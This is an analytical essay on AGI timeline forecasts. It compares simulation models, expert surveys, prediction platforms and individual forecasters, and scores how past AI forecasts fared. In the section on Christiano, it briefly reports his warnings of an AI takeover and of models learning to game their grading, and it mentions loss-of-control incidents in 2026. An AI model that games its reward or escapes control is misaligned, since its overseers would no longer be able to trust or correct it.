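Critics of the original *AI 2027* model objected that its accelerating curve largely determined the answer. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an AI with a one-hour horizon reaches one work year in 31 months. An AI with a one-second horizon, which can do almost nothing, gets there in 41 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same two AIs would need about 4 years and 8.5 years. The accelerating curve gives such similar dates for such different AIs that its forecast depends little on the evidence about what AI can do now.

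A more basic objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that even a superintelligent AI is finite, so its horizon might grow to 1,000 or 10,000 years without ever becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project agrees that exponential growth is generally more common but thinks METR's trend is an exception. Even if the curve must eventually bend upward, that is weak evidence of when the bend begins.

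Kokotajlo thought the faster growth since 2024 more likely came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning than from the start of the bend. In December 2025 he noted that other benchmarks, which nobody expected to follow such a curve, had sped up too. He thought companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning that quickly once it used most of their training compute. The later switch to uplift made the curve's shape less important but did not resolve the argument.

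A model with 33 parameters can also fit past data in many ways that lead to very different forecasts. There are too few published time horizons to determine that many parameters, and the AI Futures Project sets many of them by judgement instead. It publishes a website where anyone can change them. This makes the assumptions easy to inspect, but the width of the forecast range still depends on how uncertain the authors think they are. Unless METR's estimate is wrong, the November surprise suggests that even the most aggressive range for the speed of AI-assisted research was too narrow.

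### From AI research to everything else

Most definitions of AGI require AI to do far more than AI research. The AI Futures Model treats Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as a further milestone that follows from improving research ability, and its creators describe this part as very rough. Tadepalli thinks people with later forecasts dispute this part most often. These people expect AI to need data from medicine, law or management that skill at AI research cannot replace. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings should not change these people's minds about this step.

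The November forecast requires TED-AI to follow an SAR quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027. If they also give TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, they are assuming that an SAR arriving in 2027 has about a 70% chance of leading to TED-AI by the end of that year. A forecaster who accepts the date for the SAR but gives the second step only a 20% chance of happening that fast should give TED-AI before 2028 about 14%. In December 2025, Lifland had given superintelligence a 30% chance of following an AC within a year and a 60% chance within three.

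ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modifies the November model to show how much this matters. The new version divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which an AI can practise because it can run the large experiment and see. The other is judging whether a higher test score means the AI is more useful in practice, which is hard to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, it arrives in February 2029. The evidence does not show which rate is right, but the change moves the date by 20 months without altering the model's assumptions about compute.

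The main reply is that an SAR could help remove these limits. Human researchers are already looking for ways to make AI learn from fewer examples and keep learning while it works, and an SAR would do that research much faster. Kokotajlo argues that such breakthroughs would come soon once AI greatly accelerated research. He also thinks AI companies could partly make up for inefficient learning by training on the experience of all the AI agents their customers use.

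That reply is stronger when examples are scarce than when results are slow to appear. Suppose an AI must see the outcomes of 1,000 decisions to learn how to manage a chronic illness, and each outcome takes a year. A better algorithm might reduce the number to ten, but the AI would still have to wait a year unless hospital records already contained what it needed. More chips would not shorten the wait. TED-AI does not have to cover every remote job, so it could fail at some work of this kind and still qualify. How long the step takes therefore depends on how many jobs require unrecorded experience that people can acquire only slowly.

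## What surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms say

The assumptions in simulation models are explicit, but a few people choose most of the numbers. Surveys and prediction platforms collect predicted dates from hundreds or thousands of people, who seldom explain how they chose those dates.

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute sends LEAP's monthly questions to more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records on political and economic questions) and about 1,400 members of the public. Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), covers people who work in national security. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled their guests,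 and 59 agreed to publish their answers.

| Who answered | When | Target | Median or best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| 59 guests at the existential risk meeting | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | LEAP's definition of AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
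| LEAP superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047, same condition |
| IST's national security respondents | Before the 2026 loss-of-control incidents | AGI | 2032 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | Mid-2026 | Weaker AGI question | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | Mid-2026 | Stronger AGI question | November 2030 |

All of these answers predate the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

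### AI Impacts and the effect of wording

AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for HLMI hardly moved between the first two, from 2061 to 2060. It then fell to 2047 in little more than a year, while the median for full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116, as Sarma and colleagues report. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents because it covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a likelier cause of the drop.

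The two 2023 medians are 69 years apart, even though full automation should come no later than HLMI. This gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind. A question about tasks may make people think of translation or programming, while one about occupations may make them think of judges and nurses.

The answer format affects forecasts even when the target stays the same. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which HLMI has a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The second format produces later dates. Suppose a researcher in 2023 says HLMI is as likely as not by 2043. Asked for the chance that it arrives within 20 years, she should say 50%, but that feels bold, so she says 35%. If the chance is the same every year, 35% in 20 years implies 50% in 32, which moves her date to 2055. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in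 framing shift dates by 10 to 15 years.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk, and researchers who share that concern may have been more willing to reply. If they also expect human-level AI sooner, a survey of the whole field would give a later date than 2047.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

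The median LEAP expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median arrival date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, and the chance by the end of 2033 is lower still. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

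Panellists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035, but thinks most of the panel will take another five years to agree that it has, should answer 2040.

Answers in this format are easy to misread as probabilities. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability, then changed the wording after readers objected. If it were certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose rapid progress, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

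Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, full agreement would narrow the spread by only about 29%, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation to about 0.71 of its original value.

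LEAP also asked about METR's time horizons. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. This pace matches METR's original trend but is far slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had measured for models since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

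The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen to about two and a half years or more after 2026. A slowdown that severe would need a strong reason, and the measured trend contained no sign of one. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its reported 40-hour horizon, AI reached eight hours within months of the survey.

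The panel's views change slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The Metaculus medians

The median forecast for the weaker Metaculus question, by the user Anthony (2020), moved from August 2027 in mid-October 2025 to October 2027 later that month, and was September 2027 in mid-2026. The question can't resolve positively until someone runs a suitable Turing test and reports the result, so the forecast may include time spent waiting for a test that AI systems could already pass.

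The median Metaculus forecast for the stronger question (Matthew_Barnett, 2020) has moved much more. It was April 2030 in February 2025, October 2033 eight months later and November 2030 by mid-2026. The middle 50% range narrowed from about 17 years in late October 2025 to less than nine in mid-2026, when it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Linear interpolation between the median and the upper end of that range gives a chance of about 63% by the end of 2033, compared with less than 20% from LEAP.

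Metaculus forecasts are not always consistent across questions. On a third question, the median forecast for the time between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weak AGI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for the stronger AGI question. Medians do not add exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question. The stronger question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, which a superintelligent AI without suitable hardware might be unable to do.

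### Accounting for the years between 2027 and 2050

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, 23 years before LEAP's median forecast for AGI. Some comparisons within and between surveys show roughly how much each kind of difference can shift a forecast date.

| What differs | Comparison | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Metaculus, weaker and stronger questions | 3 years |
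| Target | AI Impacts, HLMI and full automation | 69 years |
| Answer format | AI Impacts, same target | 10 to 15 years |
| Sample | LEAP, superforecasters and experts | 3 years |
| Sample, mostly | Existential risk meeting and LEAP experts | 17 years |
| Survey date | AI Impacts, HLMI in 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
| Survey date | Metaculus, stronger question, October 2025 and mid-2026 | 3 years |

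The shifts overlap, so they add up to far more than the 23 years to be explained. The effect of answer format is probably also smaller when the expected date is near. A shift of 10 to 15 years is about half of the 24-year wait that researchers expected in 2023, and the same proportion of a four-year wait would be only two years.

How much of the gap comes from the difference in target depends on what a forecaster expects to happen after an SAR arrives. Lifland and colleagues expect TED-AI to follow quickly, so for them the difference in target explains perhaps a year or two. A LEAP panellist who thinks that medicine and law need data that accumulate slowly could accept an SAR in 2027 and still answer 2050, in which case the difference in target explains all 23 years.

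The polls by LEAP and at the existential risk meeting were taken within three months of each other, yet their medians were 17 years apart. Their definitions differ, but neither is clearly easier to meet. LEAP's requires performance at the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, whereas under the meeting's, AI can fail at almost a tenth of roles but physical work is included. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from who was polled, since people who attend a meeting about existential risk are more likely than other experts to think powerful AI is close.

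**Survey date.** The survey's date could explain anything from almost none of the gap to more than half of it. The median forecast of LEAP's experts would fall to 2037 if the results of autumn 2026 shifted their forecasts as much as the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have shifted those of AI researchers. It would hardly change if the experts reacted as mildly as they did on the ten-level scale.

The largest causes of the differences between forecasts seem to be which milestone people were asked to date and who was asked. A better survey would ask the same people to date both an SAR and AGI, using two answer formats, and repeat the questions after each major result.

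### Christiano, Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, several prominent individual forecasters gave very different dates. Mowshowitz warns that their dates often refer to different events, from the first AI with a given ability to a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, is mainly concerned with loss of control. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also discussed a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to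 Mowshowitz. Christiano expects very rapid progress, and worries that models learn to game the grading because training rewards them for high scores instead of for helping people.

A high risk of takeover within three years is different from a median of three years. Someone who gives takeover a 25% chance by the end of 2029 has good reason to be alarmed, but still thinks it probably won't have happened by then. Takeover might also require less than AGI in LEAP's sense. An AI that was excellent at hacking, persuasion and research could be dangerous even if it did other work, such as accounting, poorly.

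In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Patel's first date is easier to defend than his second. AI research resembles mathematics in some ways, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. In many other fields, nobody can score the work so quickly. A forecaster who extends the mathematical results to every field must expect either that AI researchers will solve the scoring problem or that mathematical skills will transfer.

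Ege Erdil, one of the creators of the GATE economic model, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. He has long argued that research needs computing power for experiments as well as more researchers, and that automating the economy will require abilities AI has yet to learn.

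Erdil's two figures describe different events, but treating them as one implies an annual probability that falls after 2028. A 20% chance by the start of 2029 is about 10% a year, while reaching 50% during 2040 then requires only about 4% a year. A forecaster who expects either an early breakthrough or a long period of slow progress would produce this pattern, and so would one who expects compute growth to slow around 2030.

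### Researchers who doubt present methods

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who gave that answer might still expect AGI by 2033 if they thought developers would find a new method in time. Developers have already changed their approach, and much of the improvement that used to come from larger pretraining runs now comes from reinforcement learning.

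Researchers also disagree about whether AGI is inevitable. In a University College London survey from summer 2024, before the first reasoning models, 51% of researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The survey did not include a question about when AGI would arrive.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, until they became autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Twenty of the 25 nevertheless named the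 automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

AI has advanced rapidly in coding and mathematics, which matches the first part of this shared forecast. But that doesn't help much in choosing between the academics and the company researchers, because they disagreed about what happens once AI no longer needs people to do the research, and nobody has observed that stage yet.

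The newest survey of AI researchers is about policy. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is little help in forecasting when AGI would be technically possible, since a researcher might want to slow down whether it was three years away or thirty. It matters more for forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, because that assumption becomes less safe as support for restraint grows among the people who build AI.

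### What judgement adds to the trends

Experts can consider things for which no trend exists, such as a missing ability, a change in the law or reluctance to use AI in hospitals. These matter most for demanding targets like LEAP's. Judgement adds less when a trend already measures the thing being forecast. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecasts were more cautious than METR's recent trend, and the first new measurement counted against them. The median expert in LEAP's first report gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A year after that report, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven.

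When expert forecasts agree with the trends, that is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the experts look at graphs of the same trends. If results on METR's tasks overstate progress on real work, thousands of people's forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

#### Selection and inside knowledge

Researchers choose where to work partly based on what they believe about AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2032. If half of those 200 join frontier companies but only a tenth of the others do, 56% of the researchers at those companies will expect AGI by 2032, compared with 12% of the rest. This gap would look like the effect of inside knowledge even if nobody had learned anything after joining.

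Company researchers do have inside knowledge, however, from working with models that outsiders have not seen. The best way to separate the two effects would be to ask the same people for a date before they join a company and again a year later. If their forecasts move much more than those of similar researchers who stayed in universities, what they saw inside probably explains the difference, although enthusiastic colleagues could also explain it.

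*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by AI company employees including OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan, says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories are an extremely self-selected sample, and the statement gives no date for when this might happen. It is still useful evidence that talk of rapid progress is more than advertising, because the signatories asked for the tools to slow their own industry down.

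#### Company leaders

Company leaders have the most information but also the strongest interest in being believed. Predicting early dates attracts investors and staff, and can persuade governments to treat a company as important. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that marketing may partly explain some of the boldest claims. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

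A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives keep moving their predictions so that AGI always stays the same number of years away. A forecaster can check this by recording the dates each executive predicts. If an executive says "three years" in 2023 and again in 2026, the predicted date has moved by three years and gives little information about when AGI will arrive. If the answer in 2026 is "within months", the date has at least held steady. The executives' vested interest alone is a poor reason to dismiss their forecasts, because Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

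#### Forecasting skill on unfamiliar questions

Superforecasters have no financial stake in AI and have proven forecasting skill, though mostly on questions that resolve within months and resemble past events. One commenter in the same discussion gives their 2022 AI forecasts little weight because they came before ChatGPT, included badly wrong predictions about compute, and relied on people chosen for their success at forecasting near-term politics. LEAP's superforecasters answered in 2026, so the objection about predating ChatGPT doesn't apply to them. They expected both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon earlier than the experts did.

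The best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). They could give a date for AGI under any definition, in any answer format, as often as anyone liked, which would make the effects of question wording much easier to measure. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less conventional questions, such as conditional ones. The arrival of AGI is a highly unconventional question, because there are no earlier cases to learn from and it may be decades before anyone can score the answer.

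## How earlier forecasts have fared

Many narrower forecasts about AI can already be checked, although a forecast of AGI can't be scored until AGI arrives or the date passes. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take 6 to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

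### The questions behind the verdict

Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, and several of these forecasts come from its surveys.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
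| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were far too low, though higher than most other people's. His other three formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave. One of them, $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

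The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, in November 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

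Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall bias. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters and experts both underestimated the 80% time horizon for the end of the year, but the superforecasters were slightly closer, at 3.5 hours against the experts' 3.4.

### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts shows the same bias. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

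| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models caused all four outcomes, so anyone who missed that development would probably get every question wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent. The table is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The same is true of Todd's list, where several questions depend on how good models are at mathematics and programming.

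The participants expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups, and the median of all their forecasts, were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This supports using trends to forecast a few years ahead, although the rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

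Experts have not always underestimated AI. In 2023, before progress sped up, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It judged that overall they had got the pace "just right".

### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

People who follow AI closely have been good at predicting benchmark results a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a newsletter publisher, around the start of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

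| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
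| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents correctly expected about 40% by the end of 2025, whereas Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, later forecast 32% for the end of 2026. The two groups may have started from different published scores, but the bias depends on who is forecasting.

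The same people were much worse at forecasting revenue. Part of the error came from the starting value, which was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. But they expected public concern about technology to rise far more than it did.

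Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI early, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Use of AI at work grew faster than most of Todd's fellow forecasters expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that large effects on employment and economic output would not appear by October 2026.

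Revenue can grow quickly without changing employment. If a company with 100 programmers spends $1 million on AI to help them, AI revenue rises even if all 100 keep their jobs. The correct forecasts about employment deserve only modest credit, because someone who always predicted no change would have got them right too. The record therefore shows that forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but it provides little evidence about how well they can predict job automation.

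### Claims with a deadline

Company leaders' best-known failed forecasts are mostly about what AI would do in the world by a certain date. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, collects and grades such claims. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence might arrive that year, or "next year for sure". Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata grades this false, though readers disagree about whether Amodei meant lines of code or economically useful code.

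On AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, the failures also include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Of the five settled predictions on the site, the only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

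Some bold claims were nearly right. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. An Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months after that deadline. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed an eight-hour time horizon in February, although at a 50% success rate.

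Lists like these make bold forecasters look more biased than they are. If someone predicts that AI will do something by December and it does so in March, the prediction counts as correct even though it was nine months too slow. Such a prediction can fail only by being too early, while a forecast of a benchmark score can be too high or too low. jessicata also points out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress.

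State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded since 2018, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 2025 predictions did worse than most, with two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), it was right that a Chinese developer would top a major leaderboard, but wrong that a large retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents.

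Many of the failed predictions were wrong only about timing. One from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, which took until about 2022. With half credit for partly correct answers, predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on products and company behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. In this small sample, deals and government decisions were harder to predict than research, but products and company behaviour were not. The forecasters grade themselves and attach no probabilities to their predictions, so the record cannot show whether they were overconfident.

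### Why these scores do not test AGI forecasts

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about what they imply for human-level AI. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much that rise implies about human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

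Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected AI to master a mathematics benchmark in 2030 and to reach human level four years later, but AI masters the benchmark in 2026. If the remaining work still takes four years, human-level AI arrives in 2030. But the benchmark may have been easier than the forecaster thought, in which case human-level AI could still arrive in 2034. The benchmark forecast was four years too late in either case, so we can't use that error to choose between the two dates.

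The gap between a benchmark and real work can also be smaller than expected, as it was in mathematics. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem, partly because he thought original discoveries might be much harder for it than FrontierMath problems with known answers. That gap soon closed. Nobody knows whether the same will happen in fields where answers are harder to check.

People give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast AI progress two years ahead, and they are probably at least as overconfident about AGI. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right, whatever the outcome.

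The first tests of AGI forecasts will also be weak. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts will look much better if he does, but otherwise the result will hardly separate the groups, since they will have given 99% and 91% to the right answer. One of the State of AI Report's open forecasts is just "AGI 2027", with no definition to grade it by.

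### Dates that move back and forth

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 seemed out of date within weeks. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and, in at least some attempts, solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

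Cotra's revised guess may turn out too high. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, doubling every 3.6 months would bring the frontier to about 85 hours by the end of December. Starting from the lower published figure for Astra, 12 hours, the same doubling rate would give about 25 hours, almost exactly her original forecast. When measurements are this uncertain, even a forecast less than a year ahead can be hard to score.

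At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. He thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by the summer. It didn't, so in August he lowered the figure to 15%, and his chance for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. By March 2026, several models had beaten his expectations and he had raised the 2029 figure to just under 30%. His August forecast put a two-week time horizon around the start of 2028, but extrapolation from Astra's 40 hours at the recent doubling time puts it about a year earlier.

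Moving back and forth like this can be the right response to evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a 40% chance of automating research by 2029, or a slow one, with a 10% chance. Her overall forecast is therefore 25%. A disappointing year has a 15% chance on the fast path and a 75% chance on the slow one. After such a year, the chance that AI is on the fast path falls to one in six, and her forecast falls to 15%. Then several surprisingly good models appear, which is 7.5 times as likely on the fast path as on the slow one. The chance of the fast path rises to 60%, and her forecast rises to 28%, close to where it began.

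She could not have gone straight to her final forecast, because she didn't know at the start which evidence she would see. There was a 45% chance of a disappointing year, which would lower her forecast to 15%, and a 55% chance of a better one, which would raise it to about 33%. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts average about 25%, her original forecast. If she had expected the evidence to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already.

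As years pass without AGI, a forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed year should fall if nothing else changes, but her median date can keep moving later. Sarma and colleagues describe a long-standing tendency for experts to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks. A forecaster can do this without failing to learn. If she gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance each year, she will correctly say "20 years" every time until it arrives. In 2026 she would give a 50% chance of AGI by 2046. In 2031, if AGI had not arrived and nothing else had changed, she should give about 40% for the same date.

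A long run of forecast changes in the same direction is more suspicious than a reversal, because it suggests that the forecaster reacts too little to each piece of evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier at each of its three main updates in 2026, ending with Lifland and colleagues' November forecast. But with only three updates, all would move in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.
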